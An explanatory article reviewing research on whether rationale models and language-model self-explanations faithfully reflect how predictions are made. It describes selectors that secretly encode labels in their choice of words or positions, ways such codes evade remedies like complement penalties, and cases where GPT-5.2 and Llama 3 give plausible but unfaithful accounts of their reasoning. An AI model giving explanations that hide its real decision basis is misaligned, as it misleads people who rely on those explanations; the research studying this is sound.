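# Do rationale models explain their predictions faithfully to people? What user studies and automatic metrics show

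## What is a rationale model, and what would it mean to explain itself faithfully to a person?

A rationale model is a machine-learning model that gives reasons, called a rationale, along with its predictions. A rationale can be extractive, meaning a few words picked from the input, or free-text, meaning an explanation that the model writes itself, as chatbots such as ChatGPT routinely do. Both kinds of rationale come from neural networks, whose calculations no person can follow line by line, and are meant to give people something readable instead. Someone who knows why a model produced its answer should be better able to predict what it will do next and judge when to rely on it.

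Suppose a model has to label this film review positive or negative: "The plot is thin, but the acting is fantastic and the ending memorable." The two families of rationale model do this quite differently.

### Selecting words, then predicting

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the design that most later extractive models follow. It joins two neural networks, a selector and a classifier. The selector takes in the whole review and marks each word as in or out. The classifier receives only the words marked in and predicts the label from them. The paper calls the selector the "generator" and the classifier the "encoder", and the whole design can be called a "select-then-predict model".

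*Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) represents the input as a sequence of words x = (x₁, …, xₙ). The selector produces a mask m = (m₁, …, mₙ) of ones and zeros. Multiplying the two position by position gives the rationale, z = m ⊙ x, in which every unselected word is blank. The classifier computes the prediction from z alone. If the selector keeps "fantastic" and "memorable" from the film review, the mask has ones in the ninth and thirteenth places and zeros elsewhere, and the classifier has no access to the complaint about the plot.

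Nobody tells the selector which words are the right ones. The training data consist of texts and their correct labels y, and Lei and colleagues asked only that a rationale be short and that it suffice for the prediction. Training therefore minimises the average, over the masks that the selector might produce, of

L(cls(m ⊙ x), y) + λ₁ Σ mₜ + λ₂ Σ |mₜ − mₜ₋₁|

The first term is the prediction loss, which grows as the classifier's output departs from the correct label. The second counts the selected words. The third counts the switches between "in" and "out", so it penalises a rationale scattered across the text. The designer sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂. Selecting only "fantastic" and "memorable" makes two words and three switches. Selecting the unbroken run "fantastic and the ending memorable" makes five words and one switch, which gives a lower penalty once λ₂ exceeds one and a half times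 λ₁. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) point out in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* that with no penalty the selector could keep the whole review, and the model would become an ordinary text classifier. Newer versions tend to set a length directly. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, penalise the squared distance from a target length, which for most of their models on film reviews is a tenth of the text.

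Choosing words is hard to train. A neural network learns by repeatedly calculating how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then adjusting the parameters to reduce the loss. But the selector either keeps a word or drops it, so a small change to its parameters usually leaves the mask and the loss unchanged, and training has no direction to follow. When a word does flip, the loss jumps. Averaging over every possible mask would smooth out these jumps, but it is feasible only for short texts. Thirteen words allow 8,192 masks, while the beer reviews that Lei and colleagues used run to about 145 words, which allow more than 10⁴³. Dai and Goebel also describe a "chicken and egg" problem, in which the selector depends on the classifier to learn which words matter, but the classifier can learn only from the words the selector passes on.

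The two usual remedies are policy gradient and continuous relaxation. In policy gradient, a technique from reinforcement learning, the selector samples a few masks, and training shifts its probabilities towards those with lower loss. The gradient estimates are correct on average but noisy. Paranjape and colleagues, in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (2020), found the method "quite unstable" and gave it up. Continuous relaxation lets mask values lie between 0 and 1 during training, so that a small change in the parameters makes a small change in the loss. Bastings and colleagues designed a probability distribution whose samples can be exactly 0 or 1 but which still lets gradients through. Dai and Goebel start from soft selections and gradually sharpen them until they are close to all-or-nothing.

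It is also possible to avoid joint training altogether. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, take importance scores from an ordinary classifier, use them to cut out snippets, and train a fresh classifier on the snippets alone. Their title states the appeal of the whole family. Whatever the classifier did, it did with these words, because it had no others. (Why the selector kept those words is another matter, and Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, doubt that the design explains much until someone can answer it.)

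### Writing the reasons out

A language model can explain its prediction without a separate selector. Asked about the film review, it might write, "The reviewer finds the plot weak but praises the acting and the ending, so the review is positive on balance." The timing of this text matters. In a chain of thought, the model generates the reasoning first, then an answer conditioned on both the question and that reasoning. If the model writes the explanation after its answer, the explanation is post-hoc, though the text could be identical. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, conjectured that chains of thought would reveal more of the decision process, since the reasoning at least comes before the answer.

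Both orders were in use before chatbots. In *e-SNLI* (2018), Camburu and colleagues trained small networks to judge how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether the two contradict each other. One version predicted a label and then justified it, while another wrote an explanation and used it to choose the label. The researchers checked the first hundred explanations from each version by hand, and the best explain-first version got about 64% right. An explanation that correctly describes how the sentences relate can still misrepresent how the network chose its label.

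Language models can imitate the extractive style too. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, studied ChatGPT's explanations of its own sentiment labels, which can take the form of a list of telling words such as "fantastic" and "memorable". Such a list looks like a selector's output, but the language model had the full review available when it produced the label, and nothing in its construction ties the label to the listed words. A chain of thought doesn't guarantee faithfulness either, because the question is still available to the model when it answers. Any claim that these models explain themselves faithfully therefore has to rest on evidence about their behaviour.

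### Faithful, plausible, simulatable

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines two terms that the field now uses. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process that produced the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was correct. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) had already made a similar distinction between descriptive and persuasive explanations.

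The meaning of simulatability has changed. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) called a model simulatable if a person could take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. No modern language model comes close to meeting that standard. The term is now used more loosely to mean how well an observer can predict the model's outputs, by any method.

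An explanation can be faithful without being useful to a person. Chen and colleagues give the example of a printout of the model's raw weights, which is perfectly faithful because it is the model, but which a reader can't use. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the strategies that its Claude models learn are encoded in billions of computations for every word, and even their developers don't understand how the models do most of what they do.

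The opposite case, a plausible but false explanation, is more worrying. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a vehicle would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 answered that it should continue, on the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. Many people would accept that reason. But when the researchers swapped the sexes, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. The stated principle implies continuing straight in both cases, so it cannot have been the whole basis for the first answer. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned that a judge who takes a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a reoffending prediction at face value may be worse off than with no explanation.

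Extractive rationales can also mislead readers. In an example from Shen and colleagues, a model restricted to a fifth of a film review's text extracts the phrase "life-affirming" and predicts "positive", but the full sentence has the word "not" before the phrase. The snippet accurately shows what the classifier received, yet it gives a reader the wrong idea of what the reviewer wrote.

So asking people whether an explanation is good will not settle whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Their argument also applies to the popular practice of scoring rationales by comparing them with passages that human annotators have marked. When Lei and colleagues' selector picked words to explain a beer's appearance rating, 96% of those words were in sentences that annotators had marked as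 being about appearance, compared with 81% for a baseline built on attention weights. This is an impressive result for plausibility, but a faithful rationale would score badly if the model relied on an odd cue elsewhere in the review.

Prediction is a better test because predictions can be checked against what the model actually does. Researchers disagree about how close it gets to faithfulness. Chen and colleagues treat simulatability as the special case of faithfulness in which a human does the predicting. Mayne and colleagues go further and base their test on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model on related inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg are warier of anything that rests on user performance. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which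 answers to trust and do better at their task, while learning nothing true about how the system works. These users are trying to get a job done rather than predict the model's output, but a test of prediction also has to rule out success through such cues. Jacovi and Goldberg also regard perfect faithfulness as a "unicorn" and want researchers to measure degrees of it, and prediction scores are at least graded.

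### Two ways to test a reader

The tests go back to Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and has to predict the model's output. This can be too easy. A person who sees the thirteen-word review with "fantastic" and "memorable" highlighted will guess "positive" without having learned anything about the model, because the explanation gives away the answer. Researchers call this problem label leakage. To avoid it, Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had participants study explanations on one set of examples and then make predictions on another set without explanations. A reader who has noticed across a dozen reviews that the rationale is always a lone adjective might well predict that the model will output "positive" for "Nobody could call this film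 fantastic".

In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version of counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input, the output and an explanation, and has to say what change to the input would produce a different output. Because open-ended answers are laborious to collect, Hase and Bansal had the experimenter edit the input and the person predict the new output. Most later work does the same. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered yes, and explained that people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect it to answer yes when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, but it answered no.

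Select-then-predict models complicate this second test because the mask depends on the whole input. When the text changes, the selector may pick different words, so a reader who knows the old rationale does not know the new one.

In both tests the reader has to predict the model's output, which may differ from the correct answer. "Nobody could call this film fantastic" is a negative review. A participant who predicts "negative" has understood the review but will be marked wrong if the model outputs "positive". Doshi-Velez and Kim specified that the prediction should match the model's output "regardless of the true output". Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tell their participants to guess what "the robot" will answer and leave their own opinion aside.

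Instructions may not be enough. If a model labels 90% of reviews correctly, a participant who ignores the model and labels every review correctly will match it 90% of the time. An explanation that helps people with the task itself could also raise agreement without revealing anything about the model. Hase and Bansal balanced their test items between cases the model got right and cases it got wrong, so that always giving the true label would match the model only 50% of the time.

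Experiments of this kind take time and money, so most papers that propose a new rationale model report automatic metrics instead. Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted such proxies only if they had first been validated with people, and listed the choice of proxy among the field's open problems. The most common metrics for rationales, both computed without human readers, are sufficiency, which checks whether the rationale alone preserves the prediction, and comprehensiveness, which checks whether removing the rationale weakens the prediction.

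We therefore need evidence on two questions. Does the rationale help a person predict what the model will do better than they could without it? And does an automatic score rank highly the rationales that improve those predictions?

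## Does a classifier that sees only the rationale explain itself?

The design of select-then-predict models seems to guarantee their faithfulness without any test. Jain and colleagues make this argument most directly. They say the snippet is a faithful explanation of the prediction, however complex the classifier, because the classifier received no other text. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) calls the same advantage "certification of exclusion", a guarantee that no unselected word contributed to the prediction.

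The argument is right about the classifier. The model's output is cls(m ⊙ x), so rewriting an unselected word cannot change it as long as the mask m stays fixed. But the mask depends on the whole review, so unselected words can affect the output by changing which words are selected. Replacing "thin" with "dreadful" in the thirteen-word film review, for example, might make the selector keep "dreadful" and drop "fantastic", which would probably flip the prediction.

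Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, formally separate two ways that information about the label can reach the classifier. It can come from the selected words themselves or from the selector's choice of those positions over others. They call an explanation "encoding" if the choice itself adds information, meaning that someone who already knows the words in those positions could predict the label better after learning that the selector had picked them.

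### A selector that has already decided

Zheng and colleagues describe a model in which the second route carries everything. It takes three steps to build.

1. Train an ordinary classifier, c′, on full reviews. It gives no rationale, and nobody can follow its calculations.
2. Define a selector, s′, that runs c′ on the review and then passes on the first word if c′ predicted "positive", or the first two words if c′ predicted "negative".
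3. Train a second classifier, c, to reproduce the prediction of c′ from whatever s′ passes on.

The rationale is "The" if c′ labels the film review positive and "The plot" if c′ labels it negative. The visible classifier c only has to count the words, so the whole system is as accurate as the black-box c′. The rationale also meets both of Lei and colleagues' conditions, since it is short and suffices for the prediction. Under the argument from construction, "The" is therefore a faithful explanation of the positive label.

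These rationales are a pure case of label leakage. A reader who saw a dozen of them would probably work out how they encode the output, and could then predict the output from the rationale every time, but still couldn't predict what the model would do with a new review before seeing its rationale.

Readers would not accept "The" as a reason, so Zheng and colleagues build a second version that hides the problem. In this version, s′ still gets a prediction from c′ first. If the hidden prediction is "positive", s′ selects the three most positive words in the text, and if it is "negative", the three most negative. It scores each word by how close its numerical representation is to those of words on a prepared list. For the film review, a hidden "positive" would lead it to select "fantastic" and "memorable", and a hidden "negative" would lead it to select "thin". Either rationale would look like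 a genuine reason for the prediction.

Anyone who inspects the selector will still find a complete classifier inside it. Distillation, a standard technique in which one network learns to imitate another's outputs, removes this giveaway. Here a single new selector, s, learns to imitate the combination of c′ and s′. The result is a selector followed by a classifier, with the same architecture as any other model in the family. Zheng and colleagues add that a flexible enough selector could learn the same behaviour in ordinary joint training, without anyone planning it.

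In the first version, the meaning of the selected words plays no part in the prediction. In the second, the classifier may well treat "fantastic" as praise, so the rationale is accurate about the last step, but a reader can't find out why the selector chose the praise and left out the complaint. Zheng and colleagues conclude that accepting such a rationale at face value is no different from accepting a black box's prediction. That seems a little strong, because the selector has little choice when a review contains only praise. The objection applies mainly to mixed reviews, where the selector could choose either kind of evidence and its choice determines the label.

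Jacovi and Goldberg had already named both failures in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. A "Trojan explanation" carries information in a form that its readers would not expect. The selector may encode this information in the mask or in an arbitrary feature of the selected text, such as commas for one class and full stops for another. It may also signal one class by leaving out the evidence for all the others.

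Their second failure is the "dominant selector", which predicts the label itself and then selects words that lead the classifier to the same label. In their invented example, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector has learned a correlation between "Iran" and negative reviews, so it predicts "negative" and passes on "disappointed", which leads the classifier to predict "negative" too. A reader would attribute the mistake to the word "disappointed", but changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would flip the prediction, and nothing in the rationale indicates this.

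### Do trained models behave like this?

A handmade counterexample shows that the design permits a hidden decision, but not that training ever leads to one. The clearest evidence that it does comes from an experiment on images. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) used an existing method called L2X to train a selector and a classifier jointly on handwritten digits, and allowed the selector one pixel out of 784. The pair classified 96.0% of the digits correctly, although no single pixel contains enough information to identify a digit that reliably. When a separate classifier, trained on random subsets of pixels, was given the same selections, its accuracy was 11.4%, roughly chance. The selector had identified the digit and encoded it in the position of the pixel.

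Jethani and colleagues also prove that the best jointly trained model selects at most one feature per input and uses it as a code under three conditions. The input must fully determine the label, there must be at least as many input positions as labels, and the loss must include a penalty that grows with the number of selected features. Lei and colleagues' loss includes such a penalty to keep rationales readable, but the penalty also encourages the model to use codes.

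Text models show messier versions of the same thing. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), Yu, Chang and colleagues imagined a selector that picks the first word for one class and the last word for the other. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) describes almost the same behavior in practice. In most of its cases, the selector ended up choosing the first sentence for one class and any other sentence for the other. Liu and colleagues show a beer review, which they say they cherry-picked, where the model correctly labels the beer's appearance positive but selects only a full stop as the rationale.

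Other cases are less clear. When Yu and colleagues trained Lei and colleagues' model to judge a beer's appearance under a tight word limit, it tended to select colours, such as "dark-brown/black color", and leave out "huge tan head" and "thick lacing". Yu and colleagues suspect that the selector was using some colours to signal a positive rating and others to signal a negative one. But colour is part of a beer's appearance, so some of the selected words could be real evidence for the rating. The model's accuracy was 76.4%, against 82.3% for a classifier with the full text, which suggests that the colours did not make up for what it left out.

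To measure how much the masks alone indicate about a rationale model's decision, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to predict that decision from the pattern of selected and unselected positions, with every word removed. The table gives the network's scores in percent for three designs: Lei and colleagues' original, Bastings and colleagues' version with smoother training, and FRESH, Jain and colleagues' pipeline of separately trained parts. Blanks mark models that Jacovi and Goldberg could not train successfully.

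| Task | Random guess | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| News topics | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| Full film reviews | 50.0 | 69.1 | | 54.2 |
| Clinical-trial findings | 33.3 | 33.5 | | 38.9 |
| Newsgroup topics | 5.0 | | 9.5 | 11.1 |
| Electronics reviews | 50.0 | 60.8 | | 58.4 |

Most of these scores are above chance, and a few are far above it. As Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the classifiers were using the masks as codes. Masks could also correlate with the decision without serving as a code, for example if reviewers tend to put their praise in the closing lines. Chance is also a weak baseline if a model outputs one label more often than the others. The table does rule out the assumption that masks generally carry no information about the decision.

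Liu and colleagues had a selector pick a random tenth of each beer review and trained a classifier on the selected text. It reached about 95% accuracy on its training data, but this did not carry over to new reviews, which means that the classifier had mostly memorised chance patterns. A second classifier, trained on full reviews, reached only about 58% on the same selected text, so the text held very little real sentiment. In joint training, the selector receives feedback from a classifier like the first one. If full stops happen to coincide with positive labels early on, the classifier learns to treat them as positive, and training then pushes the selector to pass on more of them.

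### How predictable is a selector?

If the problem lies in the selector, people need to understand the selector. Zheng and colleagues tested whether they could, using two trained selectors and a set of single-sentence film reviews with five labels, from strongly negative to strongly positive. One model used the continuous relaxation of Bastings and colleagues, and the other used policy gradient, as in Lei and colleagues' design. Their accuracy was 47.3% and 43.3% respectively (guessing would give about 20%), and each selected a little under a quarter of the words.

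The experiment replaced one noun, verb or adjective at a time with a near-synonym. The language model BERT generated thirty words that would fit the gap, and the replacement was the highest-ranked one that the dictionary database WordNet also listed as a synonym of the original. For instance, "piece of action moviemaking" became "slice of action moviemaking". Five graduate students checked 100 of the replacements and judged that 91 kept the sentiment. They also thought the original rationale was still adequate for all 91.

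Zheng and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the model's prediction stayed the same, and compared the rationales before and after. The rationale changed in 33.5% of cases for the relaxation model and 22.6% for the policy-gradient model, usually by a single word added or dropped. In the policy-gradient model, 78.3% of the changes fell on the replaced word, as one might expect. In the relaxation model only 29.6% did, and the others were often five or more words away. The changes were also spread over most of the sentences, so there was no obvious rule for a reader to learn.

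These percentages may partly reflect things other than a hidden code. Some of the published replacements are closer to grammatical errors than synonyms, such as "has" becoming "have" after a singular name, and a selector might reasonably respond to broken grammar. For the relaxation model, the researchers counted a word as selected if its mask value was above zero, so a shift from zero to slightly above it would count as a change. A sentence may also contain several words that would each support the label. A selector trained to select few words has to drop some of them, and its choice may be close to arbitrary.

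The design also limits what we can learn from the study about how well people predict the model. The study kept only cases where the prediction didn't change, so a reader who always guessed "same label as before" would have been right every time. Unstable rationales make the next rationale hard to predict, but they may not make the next output hard to predict.

The user study has the same limit. Graduate students with machine-learning knowledge first saw 10 examples of real rationales, each shown on a sentence before and after a replacement. Then, for each of 20 new sentence pairs, they saw two versions with different words highlighted and had to pick the model's own highlighting. Together they got 45 of 80 right, or 56%. Some said they chose based on grammar or unusual word choices, and one mentioned "lots of guessing".

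Zheng and colleagues call this basically the level of random guessing, and the data are compatible with that, since coin tosses would produce 45 or more correct answers out of 80 about one time in six. But the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 45% to 67%, so the students may also have been able to pick the right answer two times in three. Eighty answers on 20 items implies only about four participants. Answers from the same person, or about the same item, are not independent, and an interval that accounted for this would probably be wider.

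The study tested whether people could recognise the selector's behaviour after 10 examples, and didn't ask them to predict labels. Recognising that behaviour is necessary for understanding the whole model in Zheng and colleagues' sense, but it isn't the same as predicting the model's output. The study weakly supports their claim that selectors are hard to understand, but doesn't show how much this hinders a reader who wants to know what the model will do.

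### Which remedies block the counterexample?

FRESH trains its parts separately, so they can't develop a code together, and nothing rewards the extractor for sending signals. Each snippet also takes up a set share of the text, which rules out a code based on selecting one word or two. But FRESH's importance scores come from a first classifier that sees the full text, so the steps happen in the same order as in the counterexample, which also trains one part at a time. If the scores depend on what the first classifier predicted, the snippet can carry that prediction, and the second classifier will use any pattern that helps it. The table shows such patterns in FRESH's masks, though they are weaker than in the jointly trained models on most tasks. Jain and colleagues claim only that the rationale is faithful with respect to the final classifier. That guarantee still holds, but it doesn't cover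 why the snippet was selected.

Jethani and colleagues' method, REAL-X, keeps a trained selector but trains the classifier on random subsets of the input, never on the selector's choices, so the two cannot develop a private code. On the handwritten digits, REAL-X scored 93.8% with its own classifier and 86.7% when the independent classifier worked from its selections. L2X had scored 11.4% with the independent classifier. Two radiologists compared four methods on 50 chest X-rays, and REAL-X's selections had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best.

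Training the classifier on random scraps of reviews does stop the word-counting model, because the classifier doesn't learn to treat "The" as praise. It doesn't stop the disguised model. The classifier will correctly treat "fantastic" as positive and "thin" as negative, so a selector that has already predicted the label can still pass on whichever word matches it. Puli and colleagues give a very similar example, in which a review says the writer's day was terrible but the film was "not great". A selector can use "not great" to conclude that the film was bad and then pass on "terrible", which is a stronger signal of a negative label, so the classifier gets the right answer from a word about the writer's day.

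Puli and colleagues also found that REAL-X's own explanations can leave out information used to select them. In one test, the colour of one part of an image determined which of two animal pictures set the label. REAL-X used the colour to find the right picture but showed only the picture. It could not show both because the researchers had limited it to one patch out of four. They set no such limit when they asked Llama 3, a language model, to label short reviews and pick out every word it had relied on. Each review applied one adjective to the writer's day and another to the film, and some ended with an instruction to swap the two. On more than 70% of the data, Llama 3 picked the adjective that really described the film but left out the closing sentence that determined which adjective that was.

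Another defence is to check the words the selector leaves out. If it selects only "The", all the real evidence is in the discarded text. Yu and colleagues therefore add a third network, which tries to predict the label from the unselected words, and they penalise the selector when it succeeds. On beer reviews, with a tenth of the words selected, this raised the precision of one of their designs against the passages annotators had marked from 68.4% to 85.7%, while accuracy fell by about a point. On a harder version of the task, the penalty had little effect on Lei and colleagues' model. A classifier trained on the unselected words still predicted the label correctly 73.2% of the time, compared with 74.6% without the penalty. With an ideal rationale, that figure would be close to 50%.

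Zheng and colleagues describe how a selector could evade this remedy. It passes on all the relevant evidence, plus either the first word or the first two words of the text. The third network then fails because the remaining text is useless, so the penalty disappears, while the classifier can go on counting words at the start. The extra evidence also makes this counting harder to notice. Yu and colleagues prove that a short, sufficient and comprehensive rationale is optimal under their objective, but this padded rationale can meet the same three conditions. The design that benefited most from their penalty also fits the argument from construction poorly. Its selector predicts the label from the full text and then uses that prediction to choose a rationale, so the hidden decision is built into the design.

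Liu and colleagues try to remove the code during training. An additional network, the attacker, searches each text for a snippet that will make the classifier output the wrong label. If the classifier treats a full stop as positive, the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review and make the classifier output "positive". The classifier then trains to give even odds on whatever the attacker finds, so the full stop no longer signals a label. After this training, attacks on beer reviews succeeded only about half the time, which is chance with two labels. Adding the method to Lei and colleagues' design also improved overlap with the annotators' passages in all nine beer-review settings, by between 0.9 and 9 points on a 100-point scale. However, they ran the text experiments with only one random seed, and overlap measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

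The attack should defeat the word-counting model, because the attacker can expose the code by taking one word from a negative review. But Liu and colleagues show that the classifier will still treat a positive phrase as positive if such phrases are more common in positive reviews. Without this property, the method would also ruin honest models. The disguised selector works entirely through real sentiment words, so the attack doesn't affect it.

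Other recent work treats collusion as an unsolved problem and tries to limit it. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) lists several earlier fixes, including one that makes the selector and the classifier share part of their network, and proposes a new framework because the problem persists when both are large pretrained models. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* discards any saved version of the model whose selections for the two classes fall in noticeably different positions. This catches only codes based on position. Dai and Goebel (2026) still train their selector and classifier jointly, with the prediction loss guiding both. They add distillation from a teacher model, but distillation can pass on the teacher's flaws as well as its strengths, as the disguised selector shows. The fixes from 2025 have made crude codes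 easier to find and suppress, but none of the fixes described here rules out a selector that decides on a label first and then picks plausible evidence for it.

Jacovi and Goldberg accept the early decision rather than trying to prevent it. In their "predict-select-verify" scheme, the classifier first decides from the full text. A selector then looks for a snippet that supports the decision, and the same classifier has to reach the same label from the snippet alone. Because the decision comes first, the selector cannot influence it through a code. Zheng and colleagues object that a classifier may behave arbitrarily on text with most of its words missing, although Jacovi and Goldberg had partly allowed for this by including randomly masked texts in the classifier's training. The larger problem is that the scheme guarantees much less. For the film about Iran, it could highlight "disappointed"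 and confirm that the word alone yields "negative", but never reveal that "Iran" had been decisive.

Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, make a similar trade-off. They take a classifier already trained on full texts and, for each input, adjust a mask until the kept words strongly indicate the label and the removed words do not. The method has no trained selector that could signal the label to the classifier through its choice of words, and it achieved state-of-the-art results on a task of extracting whole paragraphs as rationales. But its explanations are post hoc, and the classifier sees the full text rather than only the rationale.

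Jacovi and Goldberg also mention a design that would go further, in which the selector is a summariser with no access to the task. Because its training would not involve the labels "positive" and "negative", nothing would push it to choose between them in advance. In 2020 they thought this would be hard to achieve and knew of no model that had done it. The selector would also have to summarise a review without access to the question the summary was meant to answer, so it could easily leave out the one remark that mattered.

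## Can people recover the label from the extracted rationale alone?

In a select-then-predict model, the classifier receives only the selected words, so a person can take its place. Researchers show a reader the rationale without the rest of the text and ask for the label. A reader will guess "positive" from "fantastic" and "memorable" in the thirteen-word film review, but would have to guess at random from "The" alone.

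This test is forward simulation with most of the input hidden. To score well, a rationale must leak the label, which other tests try to prevent. The test measures whether people can recognize the label from the selected words. It needs a baseline, because almost any long passage from a film review will reveal the reviewer's verdict.

### How much of a review do readers need?

Shen and colleagues, who doubted that the shortest rationales are the easiest to understand, ran the most carefully controlled test. They built LimitedInk, a select-then-predict model that ranks words in context and keeps the top ones as a rationale of any chosen length. They trained five versions, which kept 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the text. On film reviews, the best version, at 50%, had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.90, compared with 0.91 for a classifier that read the full text.

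For the user study, the researchers took 100 reviews that the model had labelled correctly. From each review they made rationales of five different lengths, and matched each rationale with a random selection that had the same number of words in a similar number of pieces. They replaced the hidden text with ellipses of random length so that readers couldn't work out how long the review was. They also divided 200 crowd workers into ten groups so that nobody saw the same review twice and could piece it together. Of these workers, 110 took part, completing 1,169 of the 1,400 planned assignments. Each assignment contained five reviews, one at each length, giving roughly 585 guesses for every combination of length and method.

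When readers saw only 10% of the text, they guessed the label correctly 61% of the time with LimitedInk's rationales and 63% of the time with random words. Shen and colleagues conclude that rationales this short help no more than random text. That is a fair reading, but the two-point gap doesn't show that the rationales were worse. With about 585 guesses for each, chance alone could produce a gap of five points in either direction.

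The paper reports a significant difference (p = 0.02), but it is a difference in which labels people chose, not in how often they were right. With "positive" coded as 1 and "negative" as 2, the averages are 1.24 for LimitedInk and 1.32 for random words. Two groups could differ on this measure and be equally accurate. The standard deviations, 0.71 and 0.54, are also too large for answers that can only be 1 or 2, so the figures probably include a third option, which workers could choose if a review looked empty.

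Longer rationales helped readers recover the label. When rationales contained 20% of the text, readers' F1 scores were 3 points higher with LimitedInk than with random words, for both positive and negative reviews. At 40%, they were 10 points higher for both. Accuracy with LimitedInk levelled off at around 40% of the text, whereas most earlier work on these reviews had extracted between 10% and 30%.

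LimitedInk's rationales helped readers recognise negative reviews better than random text did, but made no difference on positive ones. With half of the text, readers recognised 78% of negative reviews from LimitedInk's selection and 63% from a random one, compared with 84% of positive reviews from either. With 30% of the text, LimitedInk's advantage was 15 points on negative reviews and zero on positive ones. Perhaps reviewers who dislike a film still spend many words on its plot and its better moments, so a random sample misses the verdict.

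The 40% result does not establish the right length for an explanation. Each length came from a separately trained model, so the models differed in more than length. Also, showing readers more of a review, up to the full text, helps them judge it better but tells them less about which words mattered to the model.

### Passages and scattered words

Jain and colleagues had already evaluated FRESH, their pipeline of separately trained parts, by asking people to predict the label from the rationale alone, as its classifier does. They used 100 test items from each of two tasks. For film reviews, which averaged 728 words, the rationale was 30% of the text. For MultiRC, a reading-comprehension task in which the reader decides whether a proposed answer to a question is true, the rationale was 20% of a passage averaging 297 words.

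Readers saw text chosen by human annotators, at random, by Lei and colleagues' model or by FRESH. Each source except the annotators supplied both unbroken passages and scattered words. Three crowd workers labelled each item, and the majority answer counted. They also rated how easy the text was to read, from 1 to 5.

| Source of the text | Film reviews: correct (%) | Film reviews: readability | MultiRC: correct (%) | MultiRC: readability |
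|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 99 | 3.82 | 87 | 4.16 |
| Random, unbroken | 84 | 3.80 | 65 | 3.49 |
| Random, scattered | 65 | 2.07 | 58 | 2.39 |
| Lei and colleagues, unbroken | 88 | 4.17 | 57 | 3.63 |
| Lei and colleagues, scattered | 84 | 2.90 | 66 | 2.19 |
| FRESH, unbroken | 92 | 3.88 | 69 | 3.68 |
| FRESH, scattered | 87 | 3.63 | 65 | 2.50 |

People identified the correct label for 92% of film reviews from FRESH's passages, compared with 84% from random passages of the same length. With only 100 reviews, that gap is suggestive at best. Selection mattered much more for scattered words, where FRESH beat random choice by 22 points. On MultiRC, people scored only 4 points higher with FRESH's passages than with random ones, and 18 points lower than with the annotators' own, so FRESH's passages evidently left out much of what a person needs to answer.

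Readers clearly preferred unbroken passages, but they did not always recover the label more accurately from rationales that were easier to read. On MultiRC, the passages from Lei and colleagues' model were among the easier texts to read, but people labeled them with the lowest accuracy in the table. The same model's scattered words were the hardest to read, yet people's accuracy was 9 points higher with them.

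*More Than Words* (2021) also found that people work better with sentences than with isolated words. It compared people's labelling with no explanation, word-level explanations and sentence-level explanations. On a difficult dataset, sentences made people faster and more accurate, while words only slowed them down. On easy film reviews, which people labelled correctly 87% of the time without explanations, both kinds made them less accurate.

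### Predicting the model or judging the text

Shen and colleagues used only reviews that the model had labelled correctly, so participants could earn the same score by judging the review without considering the model. Jain and colleagues scored their readers against the correct label and presented the result as evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness. For film reviews, it hardly matters whether readers are scored against the correct label or the model's label, because FRESH's F1 score was about 0.94. On MultiRC it was about 0.67, so a reader who answered every question correctly would have disagreed with the model on roughly a third of them.

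In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) showed people the selected words, shuffled into a word cloud, and had them guess the label. Two people labelled 200 film reviews, and two others labelled 200 sentence pairs, using a word cloud from the first sentence and the full text of the second. Treviso and Martins scored each guess against both the classifier's output and the true label.

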